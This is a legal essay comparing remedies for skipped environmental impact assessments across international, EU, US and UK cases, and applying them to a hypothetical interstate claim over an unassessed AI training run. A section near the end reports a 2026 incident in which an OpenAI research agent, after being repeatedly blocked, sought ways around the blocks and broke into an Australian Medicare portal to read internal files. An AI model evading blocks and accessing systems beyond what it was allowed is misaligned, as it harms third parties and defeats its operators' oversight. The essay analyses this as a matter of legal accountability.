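The law on state responsibility distinguishes between a completed act and a continuing one. A soldier who fires across a border commits a completed act, even if the victim never recovers, while an army that occupies the neighbour's land remains in breach until it leaves. In *Pulp Mills* the Court in effect treated the failure to give notice as a completed act and the mill as its lasting effect. There is a good argument for this. An assessment is supposed to inform the decision to build, and a study carried out after that decision cannot do so.

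An obligation can also expire. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France's breach continued for as long as its agents were away from the island, but the tribunal would not order it to send them back because the agreed three years were over. Uruguay's duty not to build similarly expired when the talks failed.

Argentina's opposing view, that the violation continued while the mill ran, is more persuasive for some duties than for others. Once the mill was built, Uruguay could not restore the chance to discuss it beforehand. But a government that has never told its neighbour what a plant discharges is still withholding that information and can still supply it. The Court did not really face this situation in either case, because Uruguay had handed over its file by January 2006 and Costa Rica had produced studies of its road, however late, before the Court ruled. A state still withholding everything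 on the day of judgment would find it harder to argue that its breach was over.

Some duties clearly continue. In paragraph 266 of *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay must keep monitoring the mill and ensure that its owner complies with domestic rules and the river commission's standards. Both states must also enable the commission to assess the mill's effects continuously. If Uruguay stopped monitoring, it would commit a new breach, and Argentina could ask the Court to order it to resume. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than a prior assessment because it measures the plant as built and does not reopen the choice of site or design. But it can produce the evidence of harm that Argentina lacked.

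The Court's 2025 climate opinion gives the continuing view more support because it includes duties to perform a breached obligation and to revoke wrongful administrative measures (paragraphs 446 and 447). If nobody assessed a plant, the government might have to study the remaining risks now and withdraw the permit until it has done so, which would in effect give the neighbour the standstill late.

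How much this helps depends on how much of the procedure the state skipped. Uruguay had already held its talks, though late, and could have revoked the permit and reissued it the same day. A government that has neither assessed a project nor consulted anyone would have to do both before it could lawfully issue a new permit. The opinion is about ongoing greenhouse gas emissions, however, and the Court did not say it was abandoning its view of the mill.

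## Courts that order more than a declaration for a skipped procedure

The International Court of Justice gave Argentina and Nicaragua only a declaration each, but it has ordered more for a procedural breach when prisoners' lives were at stake. Courts in Europe and the United States have gone further, annulling permits over a missing or faulty assessment without requiring proof of damage. Procedural duties are therefore not inherently weak, though the results of these orders vary widely. One case ended with a 70-turbine wind farm closing, while another left an oil pipeline running for years without a valid right to cross federal land.

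### Prisoners who never heard about their consulate

Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who arrest a foreigner must tell the prisoner without delay that the consulate can help. The duty is procedural because it gives the prisoner a chance of a better defence but does not guarantee an acquittal. The Arizona authorities did not tell Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers whom a court later sentenced to death for murder, that they could get this help. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued the United States at the International Court of Justice the day before Walter's execution, and the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until judgment. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and Arizona executed Walter the same day.

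In *LaGrand* (2001), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken the Court's order for provisional measures, and settled an old dispute by ruling that such measures are binding. On the missing consular notice, the Court considered it immaterial whether the LaGrand brothers would have sought a consul's help or whether the verdict would have been different. The United States had already apologised, but the Court held that an apology is not enough when the prisoner has faced long detention or a severe penalty. If the United States failed to notify another German who then received such a sentence, it would have to "allow the review and reconsideration" of the case, by means of its own choosing.

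Mexico relied on that ruling for 52 of its nationals on death row. In *Avena and Others* (2004), the International Court of Justice found that American authorities had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights, and by fourteen votes to one it ordered review and reconsideration. Mexico had asked for annulment of the convictions and sentences. The Court refused because only the omissions before the convictions, not the convictions themselves, violated international law. Instead, American courts had to determine whether the missing notice had caused "actual prejudice" to each defendant. Mexico did not have to prove prejudice first, since the purpose of the review was to look for it. According to the Court's press release, *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals (Mexico v. United States of America)* (2004), a clemency hearing would not be enough by itself.

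American courts did very little of this. Almost five years later, Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor, a Mexican judge on the Court, complained that only one of the 51 had received the review. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Sepúlveda-Amor* (2009) records that Arkansas also reduced one man's death sentence to life imprisonment in exchange for his giving up his right to review. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the Avena judgment created an international obligation but would not be binding in domestic law unless Congress legislated. Texas executed José Medellín that August.

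By December 2018 the United States had executed six of the prisoners without review, according to the Government of Mexico's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 31 March 2004* (2018). The UN Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, but Mexico saw no realistic prospect of this because the United States has a veto. In 2005 the United States had also withdrawn from the protocol that let Mexico and Germany sue it.

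Consular help was probably useful. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Foreign Nationals* (2025) lists seven foreigners sentenced to death whom American states released on grounds of innocence, and consulates had intervened for five of them. This doesn't prove that the consulates' help led to the releases, since they may have concentrated on the strongest cases. But it supports the Court's view that the convictions should be reviewed.

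### Why the Court ordered no late assessment of the road

In the road case, the Court could similarly have ordered Costa Rica to assess the road late and act on the results. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) does not discuss this option, so the Court's reasons for not choosing it have to be inferred.

One reason may be that Nicaragua did not clearly ask for it. Its final requests did not include a late study of the stretches already built. Mexico, by contrast, had requested annulment and, failing that, review, so the Court could grant the smaller remedy.

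A better reason is that the Court had already examined the harm in the road case. The judges had heard the experts and decided that the sediment had caused no significant harm, so a late study of it would have largely repeated their work. In *Avena*, the Court left the question of prejudice to American courts, which still had to answer it.

That does not fully justify the result, because Costa Rica's late studies had not examined the future risk. Nicaragua argued that a tropical storm or hurricane would increase the sediment from the road at least tenfold, and Costa Rica had not finished building. A study of how the existing slopes would hold up in a storm would not have duplicated earlier work. The Court relied on Costa Rica to continue the repairs it had been making since 2012, which included terraced slopes, drains and sediment traps. Those repairs began after Nicaragua sued in December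 2011, so the lawsuit may have done more to protect the river than the judgment did.

The consular cases also involved far more serious consequences. In *LaGrand* the Court tied the stronger remedy to the severity of the sentence, without requiring proof that the missing notice had led to it. The Court had much less reason to go beyond a declaration for a road that added at most 2 per cent to a river's sediment.

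Argentina could have drawn a different lesson from *Avena*, where the Court explained why it had ordered Belgium in 2002 to cancel an arrest warrant for the Congo's foreign minister. The warrant broke international law, whereas the Mexicans' convictions only followed a breach. Uruguay's permits for the pulp mills look more like the warrant, because the Court found that Uruguay violated the river treaty by issuing them before the procedure was over. The Court could reply that Uruguay's duty to wait had lapsed by the time of judgment. But a permit that was unlawful when issued does not obviously become lawful because talks later fail.

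### Undoing a missing assessment in European law

European Union law has required impact assessments for many large projects since a 1985 directive. National courts apply this law against their own governments and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret it.

In *Wells* (2004), the English authorities set new working conditions for a long-idle quarry, which allowed quarrying to resume, but did not carry out an impact assessment. Delena Wells, who lived next to the quarry, asked the government to revoke or modify the permission. The European Court of Justice held that a member state must nullify the unlawful consequences of a breach of EU law. The authorities therefore had to use their powers to ensure an assessment took place, for example by revoking or suspending the permission.

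The British government objected that this would penalise the quarry's owners, on whom the directive placed no duties. The Luxembourg court accepted that they might have to stop work until the results were available, but said this was because the state had been late in carrying out its own duty. The International Court of Justice reasoned differently in the road case, where it treated it as too late to assess the stretches already built, whereas in *Wells* the state still owed the assessment and the project had to wait for it.

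The remedy has limits. *Wells* left the English court to decide whether domestic law allowed revocation or suspension or, if Ms Wells agreed, compensation instead. National deadlines for bringing a claim also apply, unless they make the right practically impossible to use.

A state may also argue that the missing or faulty assessment made no difference. The Luxembourg court addressed that argument in *Altrip* (2013), where a German municipality and local landowners opposed a flood-storage scheme on the Rhine and said its impact assessment was defective. German law required them to show that the authority might have decided differently without the defect. The court allowed national law to disregard defects that had no effect on the decision, but it would not let the claimants bear the burden of proof. A judge must decide from the developer's or the authority's evidence and the rest of the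 file, and must consider how serious the defect was, particularly whether it deprived the public of information or a chance to take part.

A rule like the one in *Altrip* would have helped Argentina, because uncertainty about what timely talks would have achieved would have counted against Uruguay. A court could have annulled the permit unless the evidence showed that the talks would have changed nothing.

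### The wind farm at Derrybrien

Ireland allowed a developer to build what was then the country's largest wind farm, at Derrybrien in County Galway, without an impact assessment. The work involved clearing large areas of forest and digging out peat up to 5.5 metres deep. In October 2003 the work caused a landslide two kilometres long, according to the European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment*. The Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, took Ireland to the Luxembourg court and won on 3 July 2008.

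That first judgment was a finding of breach, much like the one Argentina got two years later. In such a case the Luxembourg court cannot annul a national permit. But the state must take the measures needed to comply, and if it does not, the Commission can return to court and seek a financial penalty, as it did after years of inaction by Ireland.

In *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered, among other issues, whether the permits were safe because the deadline for challenging them had passed. It held that the expired deadline did not make the project lawful under the duty to assess it. *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures*, a comment by the environmental law group ClientEarth, notes that a company holding such permits may be able to claim compensation from the state.

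The judges ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of €5 million, plus €15,000 for every day until it complied. The Commission had proposed less, a lump sum of at least €1.685 million and €12,264 a day. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019), the amounts reflected the seriousness of the breach, its duration and Ireland's ability to pay. The landslide probably made the breach seem more serious, but the Commission did not have to prove that the missing assessment had caused anyone a loss.

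The daily penalty ran for 815 days. Ireland had paid €10.98 million of it in four instalments by July 2022, according to the Oireachtas (2022). The Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case* puts the last instalment at €1.245 million. These payments and the lump sum total about €17.2 million, which matches the "more than €17 million" reported in RTÉ's *EU to cease €15,000 daily fines over Galway wind farm*.

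An assessment finally took place, and on 4 February 2022 the Irish planning board refused to approve the wind farm retrospectively. Its owner, the state-controlled electricity company ESB, stopped the turbines eleven days later and decided in March to close the site permanently, a minister told the Oireachtas. According to another answer in the Oireachtas, the refusal also made the wind farm an "unauthorised development", so the county council had to issue a notice requiring activity there to stop. The Commission accepted that Ireland had complied.

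No other case here had such a drastic result, but it came more than thirteen years after the first judgment, and its benefit to the environment is doubtful. The landslide was long past, and the closure ended a source of renewable electricity. The refusal also does not show that the assessment had found the turbines harmful. According to Galway Daily's *EU Commission confirms daily fines for Derrybrien wind farm ending*, the board refused consent because no "exceptional circumstances" justified it. That test goes back to the 2008 judgment, which allowed retrospective approval only as an exception, so that developers could not gain by building first. ESB therefore had to close a project it had already built, an outcome that the International Court of Justice had warned Uruguay about in 2006 but never imposed.

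### An American pipeline without an easement

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires American federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before major decisions that significantly affect the environment. This duty is purely procedural. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a planned ski resort argued that the Forest Service needed a finished plan for limiting the damage to air quality and a deer herd. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency, holding that it had to discuss such measures but did not have to adopt them, because the act prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones.

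American courts nonetheless enforced this duty quite strictly. Claimants must show that a project threatens some concrete interest of theirs, but not that a proper statement would change the decision. In 1992 the Supreme Court gave the example of someone living next to the site of a proposed dam, who can sue over a missing statement without showing that it would cause the government to refuse the licence. If the neighbour wins, the court usually vacates (annuls) the licence.

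The Dakota Access pipeline shows how little such orders can change. The pipeline carries crude oil 1,174 miles from North Dakota to Illinois and passes under the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's only source of drinking water (Mindock, 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues*). The US Army Corps of Engineers granted an easement, a right to cross federal land, in February 2017 after a short assessment, and oil began to flow that June. In 2020 a federal judge, James Boasberg, held that the Corps should have prepared a full impact statement. He vacated the easement and ordered the owners to shut down the pipeline and empty it.

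The appeals court upheld the annulment of the easement in January 2021 but reversed the shutdown order. The annulment removed the legal right to cross the land, but the court needed an injunction to stop the oil, and that required further findings, including one of irreparable harm. When the tribe asked again, Boasberg refused because it had not shown that such harm was likely. The tribe had therefore won the annulment without proving harm, but had to prove likely harm to stop the oil. The Corps could have enforced its own rights as manager of the land but chose not to.

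The pipeline kept running while the Corps wrote the statement. In 2026 it received final approvals that nearly doubled its capacity, and on 9 October the tribe sued again. KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026) names the Corps and the federal pipeline safety agency among the defendants. The complaint is still about the likelihood of a spill and the plans for dealing with one.

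The Supreme Court has since weakened the duty further. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court had vacated the railway's approval because the impact statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, did not adequately cover additional drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement should contain, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

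Under the same decision, even a deficient statement does not necessarily require a court to vacate the approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after adding what was missing. This is close to the opposite of *Altrip*. When nobody knows whether a better assessment would have changed the decision, the uncertainty now tends to favor the project in the United States and the claimant in the European Union. The American rule makes some sense for minor gaps, where vacating a permit wastes time and money. But it works poorly for serious omissions, because what the agency might have decided depends on information it never collected.

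### Two North Sea fields

Britain has tried a remedy between annulling a permit and leaving the project alone. *Jackdaw and Rosebank* (Hamid, 2026), written for Greenpeace, describes how the Conservative government approved the Jackdaw gas field in June 2022 and the Rosebank oil field in September 2023. Greenpeace challenged both decisions. The assessments for the two fields covered the emissions from producing the oil and gas but not from burning them. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court held, in a case about oil wells in Surrey, that an assessment must include the emissions from burning. The government then stopped defending the two approvals.

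On 29 January 2025 Lord Ericht, a judge of Scotland's Court of Session, held both approvals unlawful. The companies wanted to keep them because they had already invested heavily. He decided that the public interest in lawful decisions and in the climate outweighed the companies' interests, and he quashed the approvals. However, he suspended the effect of his order while the government reconsidered, so the companies could continue building in the meantime but could not extract any oil or gas without a new consent.

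The court imposed the kind of standstill that Argentina had sought without success, but did so after the breach and applied it to the part of the project that mattered most for the climate. The standstill also led Equinor, the Norwegian company developing Rosebank, to supply the missing information. Equinor estimated in its new assessment that burning the field's output would release almost 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

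The government approved Jackdaw again on 21 October 2026, almost 21 months after the ruling. ABC News' *UK government approves natural gas project despite environmental concerns* (2026) reported that environmental groups had objected and that the government argued the gas would improve energy security. EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026) reported that gas could reach homes by the end of the month, so Shell, the field's developer, had almost finished the project before anyone formally decided whether it could produce. Refusal would have meant abandoning a nearly complete field, so the judge's decision to allow construction probably made a second approval more likely. Rosebank was still waiting for a decision on 22 October.

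### Jurisdiction, permits and penalties

In the domestic and European cases, the government could not withdraw from the court's jurisdiction. An American agency cannot refuse to be sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, and Ireland could not leave the jurisdiction of the European Court of Justice without leaving the Union. The United States, however, could withdraw from the consular protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction in *Avena*, and did so within a year of the judgment. It still had to review the 51 cases, but Mexico could no longer bring new cases under the protocol.

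Jurisdiction alone is not enough. *Avena* was a binding judgment with a well-designed remedy, but it failed because the American courts that had to carry out the review did not consider themselves bound by it. European judgments have more force within a state's legal system. After *Wells*, a claimant could ask an ordinary national judge to apply the ruling against the national government, without a new statute or diplomatic pressure.

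When a court annuls a permit, it affects the people who are spending the money, because a company needs the permit to operate lawfully and banks and insurers usually want to see it. The International Court of Justice cannot cancel a permit, but it can order a state to do so, as it ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant. Its restraint in *Pulp Mills* was therefore a choice about the appropriate remedy and not simply a limit on its powers.

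Still, the pipeline case shows that annulment achieves little if the operator can carry on without the permit. At Derrybrien, the refusal of consent triggered a duty to enforce, while the Corps had discretion to enforce and did not use it. Lord Ericht avoided this problem by stating exactly what the companies could not do.

Penalties put pressure on the government. Ireland left the 2008 finding of breach unresolved for eleven years, then reached a decision on the wind farm a little over two years after the daily penalty began. This is only one case, and €15,000 a day is a small amount for a national budget, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as the money. But unlike a declaration, the penalty made each further day of delay cost more. It also avoided the problem of causation, because its size did not depend on what the assessment would have prevented. Some AI statutes use fines in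 a similar way.

### When the agency does the paperwork and approves the same project

The main objection to all these remedies is that they only make the government decide again. An agency that wanted the project the first time usually still wants it, and it now knows what its written analysis was missing. Jackdaw and Dakota Access are both examples. In Dakota Access, the tribe spent years winning a full impact statement, and the process ended with the pipeline approved to carry nearly twice as much oil.

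Research on impact assessment gives the objection moderate support. *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect* (2007), a review of the field by Jay, Jones, Slinn and colleagues, found growing dissatisfaction with its relatively limited influence on development decisions. It is hard to measure precisely how often assessments change decisions, because nobody can observe what a government would have decided without the study. Approval rates do not settle the question, because an authority might approve nearly every project it assesses and still have improved many of them, with a different route, a smaller site or better filters. A developer who expects a bad assessment may also drop a project before applying.

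Approvals that follow a lawsuit are also an unusually hard test of whether reassessment can change a project. By the time the agencies reconsidered the projects, Jackdaw was nearly finished and Dakota Access had carried oil for years. The companies had already spent their money on particular designs, and most of the cheap changes were no longer possible. Singapore, by contrast, agreed to redraw its shoreline in the Straits of Johor while it was still unfinished. These few cases suggest that a reassessment is more likely to change a project if construction stops first. They also suggest that if construction continues, somebody with authority has to be willing to refuse a finished project, as the Irish planning board was.

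## A claim over an unassessed AI training run, step by step

Suppose a company in state A spends four months training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. A's government does not study the risks to other countries or warn anyone. Two months later the company puts the model on sale. State B, whose hospitals and banks depend on networks that the model could attack, learns of it from the launch announcement and sues.

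### Finding a court

If A were the United States or China, the claim would probably fail at once, because the International Court of Justice needs A's consent and neither country accepts its jurisdiction in general. In 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over its support for armed rebels, the United States announced that it was withdrawing its acceptance. The People's Republic of China told the United Nations in 1972 that it did not recognise an earlier Chinese government's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and it has never made its own. Among the smaller AI powers, the United Kingdom accepts the Court's jurisdiction with exceptions, but France withdrew its acceptance in 1974.

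B might instead rely on a treaty clause that gives the Court jurisdiction. The United States still has post-war treaties of friendship and commerce, with Japan and Germany for example, that allow disputes about them to go to the Court. But these treaties mainly protect traders and investors, so a complaint about AI safety would probably fall outside them, as Argentina's complaint about smells fell outside the river treaty. A state can also end such a treaty, as the United States did after Iran used one in 2018 to sue over sanctions. China usually opts out of clauses that give the Court jurisdiction when it joins a treaty.

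B could also file its claim and invite A to consent. France accepted such invitations from the Republic of the Congo in 2003 and Djibouti in 2006, but a government that has skipped the whole procedure has little reason to accept one.

The UN General Assembly can get around the need for consent by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. It can ask about any legal question, and no state can veto the request. The Court gave its climate opinion almost 28 months after the Assembly requested it on 29 March 2023. An opinion on AI could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI, which would help B in negotiations. The Court probably would not say that A had broken the law, because in the climate opinion it answered in general terms and did not determine the consequences for any particular state. The Assembly could ask about one state's conduct, as it did over the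 Chagos Archipelago, but B would then need a majority willing to single out A.

The rest of the claim matters only if B can sue, so we will assume that A made a general declaration and never withdrew it.

### Whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI

B's best argument is that the duty has always covered more than the environment. *Corfu Channel* was about naval mines, and UNIDIR finds the same reasoning in the *Tehran Hostages* case, where the Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from militants because it knew of the danger and could have acted. If a state must control private dangers on its territory because nobody else has the authority to, that duty should apply to dangerous software as well as to militants.

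*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies this argument to AI agents, which can act without constant human oversight, for example by writing and running code. It concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers both malfunction and misuse and protects companies and individuals abroad as well as governments.

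A has several good replies. Iran had specific treaty duties to protect diplomats, so *Tehran Hostages* is weak evidence of a general duty concerning dangers. Albania had to warn ships about mines it must have known about, but the Court did not hold that it had to search its waters for them. States disagree about whether they are legally bound to stop known hacking from their territory, so it is hard to argue that they have accepted a duty to study new software for unknown dangers. The duty to carry out impact assessments rests on state practice and treaties about the environment.

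The Prevention Articles give A another argument, because they cover only harm through physical consequences. In the International Law Commission's example, they cover the risk that a weapons depot will explode, but not an army's use of the weapons. If the company loses control of its model and the model shuts down B's power grid, the case resembles the explosion, and a court might accept that a blackout is physical enough. If criminals use the model to plan an attack on the grid, the case is closer to the army using its weapons. Much of the worry about AI is that people will misuse it, so A could use this distinction to exclude a large part of B's case.

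B has a respectable argument that A owed a general duty of care over a danger it knew about or should have discovered. Its argument for a separate duty to assess AI is much weaker. B should therefore rely on Donoghue's reasoning in the road case rather than Dugard's. Dugard's independent duty to assess was easier to enforce in a case about a road, but he based it on environmental instruments, so it gives B little help. Donoghue derived the duty to assess from due diligence itself. If due diligence applies to AI at all, a state that made no attempt to find out whether a model was dangerous would struggle to show that it took care.

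The law may become clearer. In April 2026, Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's work on due diligence, proposed identifying elements of due diligence that apply across all fields, potentially including information technology. But the Commission works slowly, and B would have to argue its case on the law as it stands.

### Proving the risk

B must show that the run created a risk of significant harm. In the road case the Court inferred the risk from features that anyone could measure, such as the steepness of the slopes and the distance to the river. For a training run, the equivalents might be:

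- how much computing power the company used
- whether the model could run code and reach the internet during training
- how well the company guarded the weights against theft
- how earlier versions had behaved in tests

B can see very little of this from outside. The company has the records, and A can demand them, so a court might apply the burden of proof flexibly. It also helps B that the Court gave no weight to a preliminary check that Costa Rica could not document. Once B produced enough evidence to suggest a danger, A would need to show that it had at least checked for one.

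A might say that it didn't know about the run. *From Compute to Coercion*, which is about hostile acts below the threshold of force, proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations, where these apply, by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. Those companies can identify their customers, keep records, report high-risk activity and cut off access in defined cases. The duty would still belong to the state. If A could have required such reports and chose not to, its ignorance would be a poor excuse.

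A's better defence is that nobody could have predicted what this particular model would do. Just Security concedes that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. But a regulator can inspect a chemical works without knowing which tank will burst, and B should likewise only have to show that the general type of danger was foreseeable when training began.

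The judges would also need a scientific authority. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. No body on AI has the same record. The United Nations has set up an independent scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, whose assessments might eventually fill this role. Without such assessments, the judges would have to choose between the parties' experts. In the road case, the Court could avoid that choice because even the highest estimate of sediment was small. That approach would not work for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, because estimates vary widely and the highest are substantial.

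B's case may also weaken with time. If the model has done no visible damage by the time of judgment, A will argue that there was never any risk. Dugard warned against this kind of hindsight, which would be especially tempting with AI because a model with a small chance of causing disaster will usually look harmless for years.

### The breach

If B gets this far, breach is comparatively easy to show. A has no assessment to produce, and under the climate opinion, B does not have to prove that harm followed.

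The company has probably tested its own model, and A could offer those tests as the missing assessment. An operator may write the assessment, but a state authority is supposed to check it, and no authority read these tests. A also cannot plead that its laws gave it no power over the company, because the tribunal in the *Alabama* arbitration rejected that defence when Britain raised it.

Failure to notify is harder to establish, because a model on the internet could harm almost any country, whereas a mill on a border river has one obvious neighbour. A could reasonably ask whether it had to notify every government, and B would have to explain why it was likely to be harmed. Notice through an international body would solve this, much as the river commission did for Argentina and Uruguay, but customary law does not provide such a body. The Prevention Articles would also let A withhold information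 vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. A would still have to cooperate in good faith, so this exception would justify a short notice better than silence.

### What B could obtain

An interim order during training would be the most useful remedy. B would have a stronger argument about irreparable harm than Argentina did, because weights that have spread, unlike a mill, cannot be removed. But the Court took about ten weeks to rule on the requests in *Great Belt* and *Pulp Mills*, so B would have to file within roughly the first seven weeks to get an order before a four-month run ended. B could not do so, because A never told it about the run.

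The breach therefore does more damage here than on the River Uruguay, where Argentina could see the mill being built. A proper standstill would also have been a much greater restraint here. The six months that the Prevention Articles allow for a reply are longer than the whole run, so waiting could more than double the time the company needs to produce a model. That delay would make the procedure valuable to B and very unattractive to A.

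After the launch, B could still ask for an interim order requiring A to prevent the company from publishing the weights and to share its information about the model's dangers. Orders like those over the Straits of Johor suggest that a request for information and joint study is more likely to succeed than a request for a halt. An order for information and joint study might well be more useful to B than a judgment four years later.

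The training would have ended long before that judgment. On the reasoning in *Pulp Mills*, the missing assessment would be a past breach with nothing left to stop. B should therefore direct its claim at ongoing activities, such as the sale of the model and the training of its successors. The climate opinion supports an order that A now perform the duty it skipped. But after four years the company would probably have replaced the model, so the assessment might cover a product no longer in use. If A's law had never required a permit, the Court also could not simply tell A to revoke one, because A would first have to give itself the power to stop the company.

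Restitution would mean deleting the weights. If the only copies are on the company's servers, this is technically much easier than dismantling a mill, although the company would lose what it spent on training. Like Argentina, B would face the objection that it never had a veto. If the company has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, copies may exist in dozens of countries. Restitution would then be materially impossible because A could not recover them.

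Guarantees of non-repetition would suit AI quite well, because a company that has finished one model soon starts on the next. But B would probably get them only if A ignored the judgment and let another run go ahead without an assessment.

To receive compensation, B must trace harm to both the model and A's omission. Suppose that online fraud in B rises by 2 per cent in the year after the launch. Fraud varies from year to year, and criminals use several models, so B could not easily show that this model caused the increase. Nicaragua had a similar difficulty with sediment, but its experts could estimate how much came from the road. A single break-in with good server records is easier to prove, though the loss might be little more than the cost of investigating it.

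Harm from AI may therefore be impossible to prove until it is very large. Investigators from many countries would examine a long blackout or an epidemic, and they might establish which model had helped to cause it. B would still have to show that an assessment would have revealed the danger and led A to act. Even if B proved this, A might be unable to pay, and in the worst case that some AI researchers fear, no one would survive to bring a claim.

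If the Court had jurisdiction and accepted that the duty covers AI, the likely results would be roughly these:

| Harm to B | What B could expect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | A declaration, and perhaps an order to assess a model still in use | The training is over, and B had no right to stop it |
| Small | A declaration, and compensation for some documented costs | Tracing the loss to this model and to the missing assessment |
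| Grave | A declaration, an approximate sum that may fall far short of the loss, and possibly an order to withdraw the model | Showing that A would have prevented the harm, and copies outside A's control |

B can also act outside court. Just Security mentions countermeasures, which would normally breach B's obligations to A but are lawful as a response to A's breach. For example, B might suspend a trade concession, as long as the response was proportionate and meant to make A comply. But B would be relying on its own reading of unsettled law, and would itself be in breach if that reading was wrong. A UN Security Council decision would carry more authority, but the United States and China can each veto one. B could more safely regulate the company's business within B's territory.

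### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Australia faced part of this problem in 2026. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways around the blocks. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files.

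Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, based on documents released in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

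OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. It told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. By then, 83 days had passed since the break-in. The agency's staff found the message a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the government's cyber security centre the same day. The prime minister's office heard only nine days after the email. Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of mailbox.

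Australia could show only slight harm. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the files as aggregated statistics and the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He said the agent had not accessed any individual's medical data. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It also listed systems linked to three other Australian bodies, including the Victorian health department and a crime statistics office in New South Wales, SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

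None of this makes the United States responsible. OpenAI is a private company, and its conduct would count as the state's only in special circumstances, for example if it had acted on the government's instructions. OpenAI's slow email also did not breach a state's duty to notify. Albanese and Marles directed their complaints at the company.

A claim against the United States would have to concern its own lack of care, such as letting companies give unsafeguarded agents access to the internet or not requiring them to report break-ins promptly. The Prevention Articles oblige a state to warn others of an emergency without delay, but a government can pass on only what it knows. Australia would therefore need to argue that due diligence includes making companies report. That is a sensible reading of a duty to find out about dangers, but states have not clearly accepted it for software. Australia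 could not take the argument to the International Court of Justice anyway, because the United States, unlike Australia, does not accept the Court's general jurisdiction.

Even if a court could hear it, Australia's claim would be small. Australia could ask for the extra cost of its forensic investigation, as Costa Rica did for its monitoring flights. It probably could not recover officials' regular salaries or the cost of repairing a weakness it needed to fix anyway. An assessment might well have prevented the incident, since cutting an experimental agent off from the open internet is an obvious precaution, but Australia would still have to show that the American government would have insisted on that precaution.

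The incident strengthens B's hypothetical case in two ways. First, it weakens any argument by A that a model endangers nobody until its release, because this model was not public when it broke into a foreign government's server. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the Australian government's instructions for a review of the incident, describe "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model during a research task. Second, a state will find it harder after June 2026 to say that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

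The break-in also supports the point about timing, because no interim order could have stopped it. It lasted about an hour, and Australia learned of it from the company nearly three months later. Prompt notice would have let Services Australia close the weakness sooner, though officials found no evidence of a wider compromise of its network.

According to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), besides the review, Australia sought advice on whether OpenAI had committed an offence under Australian law and ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse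 independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Another proposal would make it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

These plans are not yet binding. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no start date. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Because OpenAI does business in Australia, such a law could apply to it without the United States having to accept any court's jurisdiction. Australia would have much less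 influence over a developer with no customers or property there.

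## Whether procedural AI duties need substantive limits behind them

If state B can expect little more than a declaration after an unassessed training run, state A has little legal reason to assess the next one. A sceptic can build a general argument on this:

1. A state that skips a procedural step receives only a declaration unless someone proves harm.
2. Claimants often cannot prove harm from AI in time to do anything about it.
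3. A declaration costs a state little compared with what it gains from building first.
4. Procedural duties alone will therefore not restrain AI development.

### How well the sceptical argument holds

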